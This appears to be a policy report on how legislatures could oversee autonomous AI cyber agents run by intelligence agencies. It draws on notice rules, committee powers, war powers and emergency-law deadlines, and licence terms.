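Malik and colleagues propose replacing periodic totals with a notice for each authorised deployment. They start from a scheme that assigns legal responsibility for a cyber operation according to whose system acted, which unit deployed it and which commander answers for it. They add democratic accountability by having a legislative committee review the record and publish a finding, with classified passages removed. The finding would carry no criminal or civil liability.

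Within 72 hours of authorising the deployment, the state would send the committee:

- confirmation that it has established internally who deployed the system and who commands it;
- confirmation that it has assessed proportionality, meaning whether the expected civilian harm is excessive for the military gain;
- the range of targets and the foreseeable collateral effects.

The state would keep the underlying intelligence to itself, which makes the notice easier to accept but leaves it with little detail. An official can complete the two confirmations by ticking boxes, so the committee would learn something specific about the cyber agent only from the list of targets and effects. A more useful notice would also include the model and version, the actions the agent may take without asking, a summary of the test results, and who can shut the agent off and how. The agency could provide all of this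 without revealing its sources. Because a new version of the model can behave differently, the agency should also have to send an update when it changes the model or widens the agent's permissions.

Malik and colleagues support the rule with three past operations: Stuxnet, the program that sabotaged Iran's nuclear equipment; NotPetya, a Russian attack that did an estimated $10 billion of damage in 65 countries; and Volt Typhoon, a Chinese campaign inside American infrastructure. They find no legislative review before any of them. But these cases are weak evidence for a notice rule. The legislatures in Moscow and Beijing would be unlikely to restrain their intelligence services even if notified. For Stuxnet, the paper relies on journalists' accounts, and a covert-action notice would itself have been secret, so Congress may have been notified even though those accounts don't mention it. The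 comparison of existing statutes is a better argument for the rule because anyone can check it.

Malik and colleagues suggest that Congress could easily adopt their rule by amending the quarterly briefing statute so that the Pentagon reports each deployment. The 48-hour rule for sensitive cyber operations looks like a better law to amend, since it already requires written notice of individual operations. Congress would need to count the 48 hours from authorisation and extend the rule to all autonomous offensive agents, whatever their risk rating.

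### Committees that may not look at current operations

There must also be a committee that is allowed to receive the notice. Malik and colleagues scored six oversight bodies on whether they have legal access to secret material, can compel evidence, meet in closed session, can publish findings, and have a remit that includes AI or cyber operations.

| Oversight body | Access | Power to compel | Closed session | Public findings | AI or cyber remit |
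|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK Intelligence and Security Committee | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, after redaction and the prime minister's review | Includes the National Cyber Force, but not current operations |
| US House and Senate intelligence committees | Yes | Yes | Yes | Limited | Partial, because military operations go to other committees |
| India's Standing Committee on Defence | No | No | No | No | No |
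| Germany's Parliamentary Oversight Panel | Government must inform it but can refuse | No | Yes | Limited | Intelligence services only, not the military's cyber forces |
| France's Parliamentary Delegation on Intelligence | Yes | Limited | Yes | Limited to an annual report | Excludes current operations and the instructions for them |
| Australia's Joint Committee on Intelligence and Security | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Includes the signals agency, but not particular operations |

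Malik and colleagues conclude that at most one of the six, the American intelligence committees, could lawfully receive the 72-hour notice today, and then only for intelligence operations. They first thought five of the six looked ready, judging only by access to secrets and closed sessions. But a committee can have general access to secrets and still have no right to examine a particular operation while it is under way, which is what the notice describes. Australian law excludes particular operations, whether past, present or proposed. French law withholds current operations and the authorities' instructions about them, which include the authorisation record. Malik and colleagues explain these limits by suggesting that governments agreed to share secrets with legislators in return for a promise not to second-guess operations in progress.

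The finding needs two corrections. In Britain, the committee can normally consider a matter only if it and the prime minister agree that the matter is not part of a current operation. But the Justice and Security Act 2013 also lets it consider matters the prime minister refers to it and information the government volunteers, so the government could lawfully send the notice, although nobody could make it do so. In the United States, the defence committees already receive written notices of particular military cyber operations under the 48-hour rule, which the paper overlooks. Even so, none of the five bodies outside the United States has a firm right to hear about a current operation, and a government is least likely to volunteer a notice when it has something to hide.

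Canada, which was not among the six, offers a way to change this. Its National Security and Intelligence Committee of Parliamentarians may review any national security activity unless the activity is ongoing and the minister decides that a review would be harmful. The minister must give reasons, and the committee may review the activity once it ends. Malik and colleagues would keep that arrangement and add a duty to send the committee the authorisation record within 72 hours. The minister could give reasons for postponing the committee's review of the record but could not withhold it.

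Postponing the review until the operation ends works for a raid or a single hack. But a cyber agent might run for years, and the minister could postpone the review for just as long. The American rule on restricted findings addresses this problem by requiring the president to justify the restriction again every 180 days. A law that combined postponement with this rule would require the minister to send new reasons twice a year for as long as the agent ran.

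Malik and colleagues checked their scoring with three instances of a large language model. Each instance worked independently, using the statutes but not the paper, and scored the six bodies on the five dimensions and on whether they may lawfully receive material about a current or planned operation. Agreement among the instances was 0.82 overall on Fleiss's kappa, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. All three gave the same score in 30 of the 36 cases. On whether the bodies may lawfully receive such material, all three scored the American committees "yes", the German one "partial" and the rest "no". The instances' scores matched the researchers' exactly in only 53% of cases but were within one step in 94%. Most of the differences arose because the instances scored "partial" where the researchers had scored "yes".

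Copies of one model tend to share its mistakes, so their agreement shows that the result is repeatable but not that it is right. For example, all three copies coded Britain as a no despite the provision for volunteered information. Malik and colleagues accept that the exercise does not replace a second human coder. Agreement was also poor, at 0.24, on whether the committees can compel evidence, a power the paper's enforcement method depends on.

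### Whether questioning officials deters empty notices

An agency can send every notice on time but include almost no information. Malik and colleagues propose letting the committee summon the technical staff who carried out the internal review and question them in closed session. Members could ask whether the reviewers had read the authorisation record, how they had weighed civilian harm, and who had approved the result. They argue that a false document is easy to write, but several people who have to invent consistent answers to follow-up questions run a real risk of being caught.

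Legislators may not bother to scrutinise the notifications. In 1984 the political scientists Mathew McCubbins and Thomas Schwartz distinguished "police patrol" oversight, in which a committee regularly inspects an agency's work for problems, from "fire alarm" oversight, in which it waits for complaints. Legislators have good reason to prefer fire alarms, because other people do most of the searching and a complaint usually comes from a voter or interest group who will be grateful for help.

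Secret operations by autonomous systems prompt few complaints to the legislature. The victims are abroad and may not know who attacked them. Employees can complain, but if the cyber agent does the work of 50 analysts, the agency has 50 fewer people who might go to a committee. O'Keefe (2026) points out in *Advice and Consent for Major Governmental AI Deployments* that soldiers and civil servants have their own consciences and legal duties, which give them reasons to resist abuses, while a government could build AI systems to obey without hesitation.

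Malik and colleagues answer that the notice works as the alarm. A legislator no longer has to search a whole agency for trouble, because a dated document identifies the deployment and the people to question. However, they classify the questioning as a patrol and concede that the theory predicts legislators will do too little of it. They say they infer the deterrent effect from the design and know of no direct test of it in secret oversight.

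Questioning engineers separately could plausibly expose an empty notice if the agency claims to have held a review that never took place, because the engineers will probably contradict each other. Questioning works less well when the review was real but careless. An engineer can truthfully testify that she read the record, considered civilian harm and approved the deployment in 20 minutes. The committee then has to judge whether 20 minutes was enough, and comparing witnesses' accounts won't help it decide.

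Committee time is another constraint. If the agency sent 150 notices a year, questioning two witnesses for two hours each about every notice would take 600 hours. A committee that meets twice a week for two hours, 35 weeks a year, has 140 hours for all its business. If it instead questions witnesses about ten notices chosen at random, a false notice has about a 7% chance of being chosen. That could still deter a reviewer who would lose their career over a lie, but probably not an agency head who expects the president's protection.

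Both views have some historical support. During the Iran-Contra affair, senior officials misled congressional committees in person, and President George H. W. Bush later pardoned several of them. But those officials were protecting their own policy, and a technical reviewer usually has less to gain from lying. Legislators therefore have a reason to question the staff who did the work as well as the officials who signed the notice, and to choose some notices at random so that the agency cannot prepare its witnesses in advance.

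### Secrecy, timing and expertise

Governments object that every additional notice can leak. Malik and colleagues reply that their notice gives conclusions without the evidence, and that committees already handle such material in closed session. The covert-action statute also deters leaks by requiring the president to record which members received a restricted finding and when.

Limiting who is briefed also makes oversight worse. The Congressional Research Service's *Covert Action and Clandestine Activities of the Intelligence Community* (2018) describes some notifications as briefings with no written record or note-taking. A member who cannot take notes or ask a specialist will struggle to judge an AI agent's test results. For autonomous systems, it would make more sense to restrict details of the target than details of the software. Cleared technical staff could then examine the model's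 record even if only eight members knew which country it was operating in.

Notice after authorisation appeals to agencies mainly because it does not delay operations. But the system may have finished its work before the committee reads the notice, and the agency may by then depend on the system. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, similarly argues that Congress finds it much harder to limit military AI once the forces have bought a system, built their routines around it and given contractors a stake in it.

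O'Keefe would go further and require approval in advance. Congress would choose "Protected Use Cases" in which agencies could not use AI without specific permission. He suggests criminal investigation, prosecution, domestic intelligence work and domestic military deployments. The president would submit a description of the system with its test results, safeguards and permitted users, and Congress would approve it, with any changes, through an ordinary statute. Agencies could develop and test systems without permission, and narrow AI systems would be exempt. This would give legislators far more control than a notice does, but each deployment would need a majority in both houses and the president's signature (or enough votes to override a veto), which would take too long for most cyber operations.

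For the cyber agent, a law could require separate notices for the programme and for each operation. The agency would notify the committee 30 days before first using the agent. This notice would cover the model, permissions and test results. The agency would then notify the committee within 72 hours of authorising each new operation. Members would have time to study the software while it was still easy to change, and the later notices could be short because they would cover only targets and effects.

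These schemes all depend on members understanding what they receive. Malik and colleagues cite Amy Zegart's *Eyes on Spies* (2011) for persistent weaknesses in how Congress oversees intelligence. Zegart traced them largely to rules that keep members from building expertise and to the division of budget power among committees. More notices would not fix either problem. O'Keefe proposes a Congressional AI Research Office with cleared staff and secure computers, so that Congress would not depend on the executive's account of its own systems. Some of its staff would work for the majority, some for the minority and some for both. A smaller version would be useful even under a simple notice rule, since a few engineers could read all 150 notices and tell members which ten deserved a hearing, in addition to those picked at random.

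### Late and empty notices

When notice of a covert action is late, present law requires only that an explanation accompany the report. Under the proposal from Malik and colleagues, a failure to notify would trigger a separate reporting duty, but an agency that ignored the first duty may well ignore the second. O'Keefe would impose civil and criminal penalties on employees and vendors who wilfully take part in an unapproved deployment. These penalties could deter vendors, because a company that supplies the model has its own lawyers and little wish to break the law for a customer. But criminal charges would depend on the Justice Department, which is part of the same executive branch as the agency.

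Congress's control of money is a more direct tool. Under the U.S. Code, agencies may not spend anything on a covert action until the president has issued a finding, but the funding does not depend on whether the committees have received that finding. For autonomous agents, Congress could make spending depend on a dated receipt from the committee. If the committee had no notice within 72 hours of an official authorising an agent, the agency would have to stop paying for the agent and switch it off. Finance officials would have a personal reason to ask for the receipt, since federal law already punishes employees who spend money that Congress has not provided.

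The law would also have to define what counts as a complete notice. If the committee could reject any notice it found unsatisfactory, it would have a veto over operations rather than just a right to be informed. A narrower rule would list the required items and release the money once each had an answer. A missing answer would then stop the agent, but a false or careless one would not, and the committee would still have to find such answers by questioning the people who wrote them.

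## What war powers and emergency laws show about time limits

The intelligence agency could give complete notice and still run its cyber agent for years. A legislature that wants the permission to end needs a deadline that officials will obey. Legislatures have set deadlines on wars, emergencies and surveillance for half a century, and executives have continued past many of them, usually because they could decide when the time limit began or renew their own permission.

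### The War Powers Resolution

Congress passed the War Powers Resolution over President Nixon's veto in 1973. The president must report to Congress within 48 hours of sending forces into actual or clearly imminent hostilities. Some other deployments of combat-equipped troops also require a report, but only actual or imminent hostilities start a 60-day clock. When the 60 days run out, the president must withdraw the forces unless Congress has declared war, authorised the operation, extended the period by law, or cannot meet because of an armed attack on the country. The president can extend the deadline by up to 30 days by certifying in writing that the troops need the time to withdraw safely.

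The Cipher Brief's *Operation Midnight and the President's War Powers* explains that Congress set the 60-day limit to try to make presidents win its approval for a war. A majority in either house can refuse a president permission to start a war, but if the president can start one alone, Congress has to pass a law to end it, and overriding a veto of that law takes two-thirds of both houses. Congress passed such laws over Yemen in 2019 and Iran in 2020, but President Trump vetoed both and Congress failed to override him.

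The clock starts when the report is submitted or when it was due, whichever is earlier, so a president should not be able to delay it by reporting late or under the wrong provision. In practice, presidents rarely say which provision they are reporting under. The Congressional Research Service counted 168 reports from 1975 to March 2017, and only one cited the provision that starts the clock. President Ford sent that report in 1975 after Cambodian forces seized the American merchant ship Mayaguez, and the fighting had ended by the time he sent it.

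Congress can start the 60-day clock itself, as it did for the marines in Lebanon. A law of October 1983 declared that the clock had started on 29 August and authorised the marines to stay for 18 months. President Reagan withdrew them in early 1984, after a bomb had killed 241 American servicemen, so the 18-month limit was never tested.

### Hostilities without American casualties

Congress received reports on the 2011 bombing of Libya on time. President Obama sent the first on 21 March, two days after the strikes began, so the War Powers Resolution's 60-day limit ended on 20 May, but NATO's campaign lasted until October. In June, Harold Koh, the State Department's legal adviser, told the Senate that the American part in the campaign did not amount to "hostilities". He argued that the mission, the danger to American troops, the risk of escalation and the use of American force were all limited.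 Senior lawyers at the Pentagon and the Justice Department reportedly disagreed, but Obama accepted Koh's argument.

On 24 June 2011 the House rejected both a resolution authorising the operation, by 295 votes to 123, and a bill to restrict the money for it, by 238 to 180.

The Trump administration took the argument further in 2025. That September, American forces began destroying boats in the Caribbean that the administration said were carrying drugs, and the 60-day limit ran out in early November. According to press reports, a Justice Department lawyer told members of Congress that the strikes were not hostilities because most used drones launched from ships too far away for the boats' crews to endanger any American.

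Under that reasoning, an autonomous cyber agent could attack foreign networks indefinitely without starting the clock, because it has no crew and its operators may be safe in the United States. A time limit for such systems therefore can't depend on whether the side using them is in danger.

### The Iran war of 2026

American and Israeli forces attacked Iran on 28 February 2026. Trump notified Congress on 2 March, which made 1 May the 60-day deadline under the War Powers Resolution, according to CBS News' *As Iran war nears key 60-day deadline, Congress and Trump face choices*. A ceasefire began on 7 April. As the deadline approached, Rimmer (2026), in *Trump is supposed to get Congress' approval*, found that lawmakers disagreed on when it fell. Some Republicans did not count the days of ceasefire. Others thought the president could take another 30 days, although the Resolution allows these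 only for withdrawing safely. Senator Adam Schiff argued that Trump had never had 60 days, because Iran had not attacked the United States and was not about to.

Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told senators on 30 April that the clock "pauses or stops" during a ceasefire. Trump told Congress the next day that hostilities had "terminated", according to PBS News' *Trump says deadline for Congress to approve Iran war doesn't apply* (2026). American ships were still blockading Iranian ports. The administration also used substitutes for the word "war", including "excursion" and "skirmish", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Trump calls it a war, then a 'military conflict.'* (2026).

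Strikes resumed on 7 July. Trump's letter to Congress was dated 10 July, a day after the 48-hour deadline, according to CBS News' *Military action against Iran formally restarted last week, Trump told lawmakers*. NDTV's *Trump Sends Congress Formal Notice That Iran Conflict Has Resumed* reports that the administration saw this letter as starting a new 60-day period.

Hegseth had left open whether a ceasefire pauses the clock or stops it. The ceasefire came 36 days after the first notice. If it only paused the clock, 24 days remained in July and the deadline was 31 July. If the war had ended and a new one had begun, the second report was due on 9 July and the president had until 7 September. A government that can restart the count this way could fight for 59 days, stop briefly and fight for another 59. The war continued past even the later deadline, and a lawsuit of 24 September described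 air strikes and a naval blockade as still under way.

On 3 June the House voted 215 to 208 for a resolution directing the president to withdraw from the war, and on 23 June the Senate agreed by 50 to 48, according to NIAC Action's *Congress Must Sue Trump to End Illegal Iran War*. It was the first concurrent resolution under the 1973 law to pass both houses. Such resolutions do not go to the president for signature, and a Supreme Court ruling of 1983 put their legal force in doubt. A White House official quoted in Zengerle (2026), *US Senate joins House in voting to halt Iran war*, said that the resolution had no force of law and that hostilities had ended anyway. Hostilities resumed two weeks later. By late September the Senate had voted on 14 war powers resolutions and approved two, while the House had approved three of six, according to Scripps News' *Iranian-American group sues Trump,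 claiming Iran war is unconstitutional without Congressional approval*.

*Reasserting Congressional War Powers* (Ruhl, 2026) describes the Resolution as mainly a minimal reporting framework, which was a fair description before 2026. *Why 60-day War Powers Resolution Deadline Doesn't Constrain Presidents* (NDTV, 2026) goes further and calls the 60-day mark toothless. That is right about its legal effect, but the deadline did have some political effect. Senator John Curtis, a Republican, had announced that he would not support the war beyond 60 days without a vote. Senator Susan Collins, also a Republican, first voted to end the war on 30 April, the day before the deadline, and cited the 60 days as her reason. The deadline gave wavering members of the president's party a date on which to change their minds without having opposed the war from the start, but it could not make the president act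 on their votes.

### Emergencies and authorisations without a real end

Under the National Emergencies Act of 1976, an emergency ends automatically on its anniversary unless the president, during the 90 days before, publishes a notice continuing it and sends the notice to Congress. The president needs nobody's agreement, and a one-page notice is enough. The oldest emergency still in force is the one President Carter declared in November 1979, when Iranian students held American diplomats hostage. Presidents had renewed it 46 times by the end of 2025, when about 50 emergencies were in force.

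The Act also requires each house to meet every six months to consider a vote on ending each emergency. Congress ignored this requirement for more than 40 years. It has ended only one emergency, the one for COVID-19. President Biden signed that resolution in April 2023, a month before he had planned to end the emergency himself. Congress also voted twice in 2019 to end the emergency that President Trump had declared at the Mexican border, but he vetoed both resolutions.

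Legislatures can also evade deadlines when the majority doesn't want to vote. The Act lets members force a vote through a fast procedure, which gives the committee a deadline counted in calendar days. In March 2025 the House majority blocked this procedure for the emergencies behind Trump's tariffs on Canada, Mexico and China. It adopted a rule that no day in the rest of that year's session would count as a calendar day for this purpose.

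Congress set no end date for its authorisation of force after the attacks of 11 September 2001. The law allows the president to use force against those who carried out the attacks or harboured them. The Los Angeles Times notes that such an authority, without a time limit, can pass from one administration to the next. The Congressional Research Service found that presidents had cited it for action in 14 countries by 2016. From 2014 they used it against Islamic State, which did not exist under that name in 2001, on the theory that the group had grown out of al-Qaeda's Iraqi branch. The authorisation is now 25 years old. Congress repealed its separate 2002 authorisation for war in Iraq only in December 2025, long after the government it targeted had fallen.

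A permission for the cyber agent with no end date would probably last in the same way. The agency could replace the model, add new targets and still cite the original vote. Any member who wanted to end the permission would need a new law.

### Surveillance after its expiry date

Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act lets agencies collect the communications of foreigners abroad with the help of American companies. It has an expiry date that the executive cannot change. Congress renewed it on time from 2008 until 2026, often adding safeguards.

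In April 2026 Congress could not agree on a long renewal of the surveillance authority and moved its expiry from 20 to 30 April, as Broadband Breakfast's *Congress Extends Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act Deadline* (2026) reports. A second short extension followed. The House passed a renewal until 2029 by 235 to 191, but the Senate voted 52 to 47 against taking it up. Roll Call's *House vote puts surveillance authority on path to lapse* (2026) reports that the House failed to pass another short extension on 11 June, as members left for a recess. The authority lapsed the next day.

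The surveillance continued because a federal court approves the programme each year, and Congress had provided that an approval already in force would outlast the statute. The current approval runs until 17 March 2027, nine months after the lapse, and companies must still hand over data until then (McDaniel, 2026, *A key U.S. spy tool is set to lapse on Friday*). Congress had still not renewed the law in late November, when the Director of National Intelligence told a hearing that the lapse had not substantially reduced collection, according to Banner and Backbone's *Is a Must-Pass Bill the Only Way to Renew Section 702?*

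The expiry has still affected the bargaining. Members of both parties used the deadlines to press for limits on searches of Americans' data, and the House bill included monthly reviews of those searches and criminal penalties for knowingly breaking the rules. Representative Jim Himes will chair the House Intelligence Committee from January. He urged Republicans to renew the programme before then because the next Congress would pass "a very different 702", according to Mother Jones' *Top intelligence Democrat says GOP should renew spy program* (2026). If the law were permanent, the programme's supporters would have had little reason to offer concessions.

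Deadlines also give people leverage in unrelated disputes. Shutt reports in *A US spying law expires amid distrust of Trump moves* that negotiations stopped when Trump chose Bill Pulte, a housing official, to run the intelligence director's office temporarily, although the surveillance programme's merits had not changed. Authorisation for a useful AI system could lapse over a similar dispute if it needed a vote by a set date.

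The run-on period reduced that risk. But Senator Chuck Grassley warned that it might not work, since companies might challenge their duties in court, and some carriers had said in April that they might stop taking part after an expiry because of their legal liability. Their reluctance is one of the few things that could have given the lapse a practical effect.

### Parliaments that have to approve

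Unlike the American rules, Germany's Parliamentary Participation Act of 2005 requires the government to get the Bundestag's consent before it sends armed forces abroad on a mission where fighting is likely. Its request must state the mission, the area, the maximum number of soldiers, the planned duration and the expected cost. The Bundestag can accept or reject the request but not amend it. For minor missions, consent is automatic unless a parliamentary group or 5% of members ask for a debate within seven days.

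When danger is imminent, the government can deploy troops first, but it must inform the Bundestag and request its consent without delay. If the Bundestag refuses, the mission ends. The Bundestag can also withdraw its consent at any time. When the government asks for an extension, the existing mission counts as approved for two sitting days after members receive the request, so a short delay in parliament does not leave the troops without authorisation.

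The Bundestag has yet to refuse a government's request to deploy troops, but the vote still restrains governments because they avoid requests they might lose. In November 2001 Chancellor Schröder had to combine the vote on joining the American campaign against al-Qaeda with a vote of confidence, and he won with two votes to spare.

Germany's Constitutional Court enforces the rule. The Free Democrats sued over German crews on NATO surveillance flights above Turkey during the 2003 Iraq war, and in 2008, five years after the flights ended, the court ruled that the government should have asked for the Bundestag's consent. In 2015 it ruled on a February 2011 mission in which German soldiers flew more than 130 people out of Libya in a few hours. It held that it could fully review a claim of imminent danger, but that the government did not need a vote on a mission that had ended before the Bundestag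 could decide.

The French government can start a military intervention abroad without parliament's approval. Under Article 35 of the constitution, as amended in 2008, it must inform parliament of the intervention and its aims within three days of the start. Parliament may debate the intervention at this stage but not vote on it. If the intervention lasts longer than four months, the government must ask parliament to authorise its extension. If parliament is not sitting at that point, it votes in the next session.

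French governments have held these votes, and parliament has approved every extension. The National Assembly approved the Libya extension in July 2011 by 482 to 27. But Article 35 requires only one vote. Parliament approved the extension of the operation in Mali in April 2013. In August 2014 the government merged that operation into a larger one across five Sahel countries, under a new name and without another Article 35 vote, and French troops stayed in Mali until August 2022.

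Britain's Civil Contingencies Act 2004 sets the strictest time limits of these laws. It allows ministers to make emergency regulations that can override ordinary statutes. Ministers must lay the regulations before Parliament as soon as is reasonably practicable, and the regulations lapse seven days later unless both houses have approved them. Even with approval, they lapse 30 days after ministers made them, although ministers can then make new ones and face another vote. If Parliament is in recess, it must meet within five days.

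No government has used these powers. When COVID-19 arrived in 2020, ministers relied on public health law, which gave them more time before a vote. The first English lockdown began on 26 March, and the Commons did not vote on the regulations until 4 May, 39 days later. The Act's time limit has never failed, but mainly because ministers could choose a law with a longer one. A strict expiry date for AI systems would encourage agencies to do the same if they had any other legal basis for running them.

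### Starting and counting the clock

| Law | Who must act for the activity to continue | If they don't act | Record |
|---|---|---|---|
| War Powers Resolution | Congress, by law | Forces must leave, but no outside body has enforced it | One of 168 reports to March 2017 cited the clock |
| National Emergencies Act | The president alone | The emergency ends | About 50 in force in 2025; Congress has ended one |
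| 2001 force authorisation | Nobody | The authority continues | In force for 25 years |
| FISA section 702 | Congress, by law | The statute lapses, but court approvals run on | Lapsed in June 2026; collection continues |
| German participation act | The government must ask and the Bundestag approve | The mission ends | No request refused |
| French Article 35 | Parliament, once, after four months | The text does not say | No extension refused |
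| UK Civil Contingencies Act | Both houses within seven days | The regulations lapse | Never used |

The War Powers clock failed because its start depends on "hostilities", a term the president's own lawyers interpret. Britain's seven-day limit runs from the moment ministers lay a document before Parliament, which nobody can dispute. A clear start is even easier to set for software, because computers record when an agent first connects to a real target. A law could start the clock at that connection, however little danger the agency's staff face.

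The time limit should run on calendar days from first use, including days when the agent is idle, and should carry over to any modified version doing the same job. Otherwise an agency could avoid the limit by pausing or relabelling the agent. A ceasefire with Iran took weeks of diplomacy, but an agency can stop a cyber agent and restart it a minute later. It can also retrain the model and call the result a new system, as France renamed its operation in the Sahel.

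However the days are counted, a time limit cannot stop an operation that finishes before it expires. Sixty days is short for a war, but an agent might enter a network, copy the files and disable the servers in an afternoon. Under the German court's 2015 ruling, an operation that ends before parliament can meet does not need a parliamentary vote. For autonomous systems, an expiry date is therefore useful mainly on the programme that keeps launching operations, and does little to limit any single operation.

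### Making the end automatic

Soldiers can't leave a country the moment their legal authority ends, which is why the War Powers Resolution allows 30 days for withdrawal. Most software can stop at once, and the agency could also give the agent access credentials that expire with its legal permission unless someone renews them. Stopping by default is therefore more realistic for software than for an army. But the agency would normally issue the credentials itself, so officials willing to ignore a deadline could renew them. The legislature would need someone outside the agency to control renewals, or at least to see a record of each one.

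An agent that defends a hospital's network is harder to switch off safely, because staff need time to take over its work. A short extension, like Germany's two sitting days, suits such a case better than a long one, and Section 702 shows the risk of a long one. If the agency's permission lasted 180 days but let officials approve individual operations for a year, an operation approved on day 179 would continue for almost a year after the permission ended. Drafters can prevent this by making every approval end on the same day as the permission behind it, apart from a short handover.

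The law must also require legislators to vote. Under the British rule that brings Parliament back, what happened to Section 702 would not have depended on the recess of June 2026, and a legislature could adopt that rule for AI without changing anything else. The number of votes is a bigger obstacle. The Bundestag deals with roughly ten military missions at a time, but a government could run thousands of agents. Members could realistically vote on a few programmes, each with limits on the number of copies, the targets and the actions allowed without human approval, much as a German mandate limits the number of soldiers and the area.

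### Money and courts

Congress has ended military operations most reliably by banning spending on them. In 1973 it barred spending on combat in Indochina after 15 August, and the bombing of Cambodia stopped that day. In 1993 it barred most spending on the mission in Somalia after 31 March 1994, and the troops left on time. But President Nixon had accepted the August date as a compromise after vetoing an earlier cut-off, and President Clinton had promised the March date before Congress set it.

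Refusing new money is a weaker check. Mediafax's *Deputații americani votează pentru retragerea trupelor SUA din confruntările cu Iranul* reports a Congressional Budget Office estimate that the Iran war cost about $38 billion by 1 August. A package with up to $73 billion for the war stalled in the Senate, yet the fighting went on with money the Pentagon already had. Approving money can also be taken as consent to a war, and The Cipher Brief recounts that courts interpreted continued funding this way during the Vietnam War. The 1973 Resolution was meant to rule out that inference, but in 2000 the Justice Department still argued that a spending bill had authorised the bombing of Kosovo beyond 60 days.

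A war costs so much that a president eventually has to ask Congress for more money. A cyber agent may cost less than the analysts it replaces, and the agency could pay for it out of an ordinary computing budget for years. Congress therefore can't rely on funding requests to limit software as they limit wars. A ban on spending after a fixed date can still work if it names the programme and covers every budget the agency might use.

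Courts have been least willing to intervene where the American deadlines are weakest. They have often dismissed challenges to wars, either because they consider the dispute a matter for the elected branches or because the people suing cannot show a concrete injury of their own. The September 2026 suit over Iran relies on people who lost relatives in the bombing to show such an injury. On 4 December its lawyers asked the judge to rule the war unconstitutional without a trial, according to Common Dreams' *In ‘Pioneering’ Case, Iran War Victims Ask Court*. A ruling on the merits would be a larger change than any of the votes in Congress.

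American judges have acted quickly when a president's order hit a business at home. President Truman seized the country's steel mills in April 1952, the owners sued, and the Supreme Court ruled against him within eight weeks. Like the steel owners, an AI company whose model the government has suspended knows about the order, loses money every day and can afford lawyers, so it can sue to enforce a time limit on the order. The foreign victims of a secret cyber agent may never learn who attacked them, and so may never sue. Germany solves part of this problem by letting parliamentary groups sue. Whether Congress could give its members a similar right is a constitutional question.

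The company that supplies the agency's model might be a more practical enforcer than a court. Some telephone carriers were reluctant to help with surveillance without valid legal authority. A statute could make the supplier similarly reluctant by protecting it from lawsuits only while the authorisation lasts and making it liable if it serves the agent afterwards. This would work only while the model runs on the supplier's servers, because the supplier couldn't switch off a copy held by the agency.

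## Setting the length of an authorisation and the test for renewal

Somebody has to choose the expiry date and decide what the intelligence agency must show to renew the authorisation, even if the agency cannot move the deadline itself. Existing licences vary too widely to be a guide to the right length. The European Union approves some medicines for one year at a time, while the United States licenses a new nuclear reactor for up to 40 years. For an AI system, the term should depend on how fast the facts behind the approval go out of date and how many reviews the examiners can do properly.

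### How much growth to allow between reviews

One way to set the term is to decide how much growth in AI capability to allow between reviews. If capability doubles every d months and the regulator tolerates growth by a factor of k, the term can be at most d × log2(k) months, where log2(k) is the number of doublings needed to grow by a factor of k.

In 2025 METR estimated that the time horizon of AI systems had doubled about every seven months since 2019, and closer to every four months towards the end of that period. The authorisation terms below are calculated from those two rates.

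| Growth tolerated between reviews | Longest term if capability doubles every 4 months | Longest term if it doubles every 7 months |
|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 4 months | 7 months |
| 4 times | 8 months | 14 months |
| 8 times | 12 months | 21 months |

These terms are shorter when the tests are old, because growth since the tests counts too. If the tests were six weeks old at approval, a four-month term becomes two and a half months.

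Nobody can calculate the right k, because a model that can finish a task twice as long is not necessarily twice as dangerous, and the danger may jump when a model first manages a whole intrusion without help. The formula is more useful for working out how much growth in capability a given term allows. If capability doubles every four months, a legislature that picks a two-year term is accepting six doublings, or 64-fold growth, perhaps without realising it.

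The formula also describes the leading models of the day, whereas the agency's permission may cover a single model with fixed weights. That model does not improve by itself, but the agency can connect it to new tools, add better planning software or give it to less careful operators, and outsiders can discover new ways to misuse it. The June 2026 order against Anthropic's Fable 5 came three days after the model's release, sooner than any practical expiry date. According to Perez, the government cited a demonstrated way to bypass the filters that diverted requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry to a weaker model. Anthropic called the bypass narrow and already known, but trained a new filter to block it before restoring the model worldwide on 1 July.

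A fixed model can also become less of a concern over time, as public models match its abilities and defenders repair the flaws it exploits. The formula therefore works best where the agency may swap in newer models under the same authorisation. An authorisation tied to one version can last longer, provided that certain changes end it early.

### Terms that end when the system changes

*Fifty Years of Specification Completeness* (2026) models its advice on an aviation standard that lists the changes after which a software tool must be qualified again. It recommends that an AI approval list the events that end it, set an expiry date that applies even if none of them occurs, and identify the person who must start the new review. For the cyber agent, the events could include a new model version, a new tool, a new type of target and any serious incident.

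Someone still has to judge whether a change is big enough, and the engineers who made it will usually judge first. Small changes also add up. Twenty updates that each made the agent 5% more capable would make it about 2.7 times as capable, though none would look significant alone. The fixed date protects against this.

### How long existing permissions last

| Permission | First term | Renewal | If the renewal is late |
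|---|---|---|---|
| Authority to operate, US State Department | Up to 3 years | Every 3 years, or on a significant change | Policy is to disconnect the system |
| US nuclear reactor licence | Up to 40 years | Up to 20 years at a time | Licence continues if the operator applied at least 5 years ahead |
| EU conditional approval of a medicine | 1 year | Yearly | Approval continues during the review |
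| US conditional approval of an animal drug | 1 year | Yearly, at most four times | Ends after 5 years without full approval |

The closest model to what the agency would need is the authority to operate, a senior official's written acceptance of the security risks of a government IT system. GAO's *State Cybersecurity* (2023), an audit from Congress's watchdog, found that 276 of the State Department's 494 systems (56%) had no authorisation in June 2021, including 15 of its most valuable systems. All 276 were critical to the department's missions, so the policy of disconnecting unauthorised systems was hard to follow.

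State Department OIG's *Management Assistance Report* (2017) had already found expired authorisations on 212 of 396 systems and no recorded expiry date for another 91. The department's lists gave different totals for its systems (396, 413 and 549), so it could not reliably say which needed renewing. The authorisation for its central consular database expired in March 2016, and the department did not renew it until July 2017. A passport system whose authorisation had lapsed got a two-year extension, and the inspectors closed the matter after seeing the paperwork.

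Officials told GAO that they lacked money, staff and expertise, and that the bureaus running the systems put other work first. They later said that about 72% of systems had authorisation, but gave the auditors no verifiable evidence. GAO's *Cybersecurity* (2023), which tracks the audit's recommendations, still listed this one as open in June 2026. The rule that a system without permission stops was much weaker in practice than on paper, because the department that would have had to disconnect the systems also needed them.

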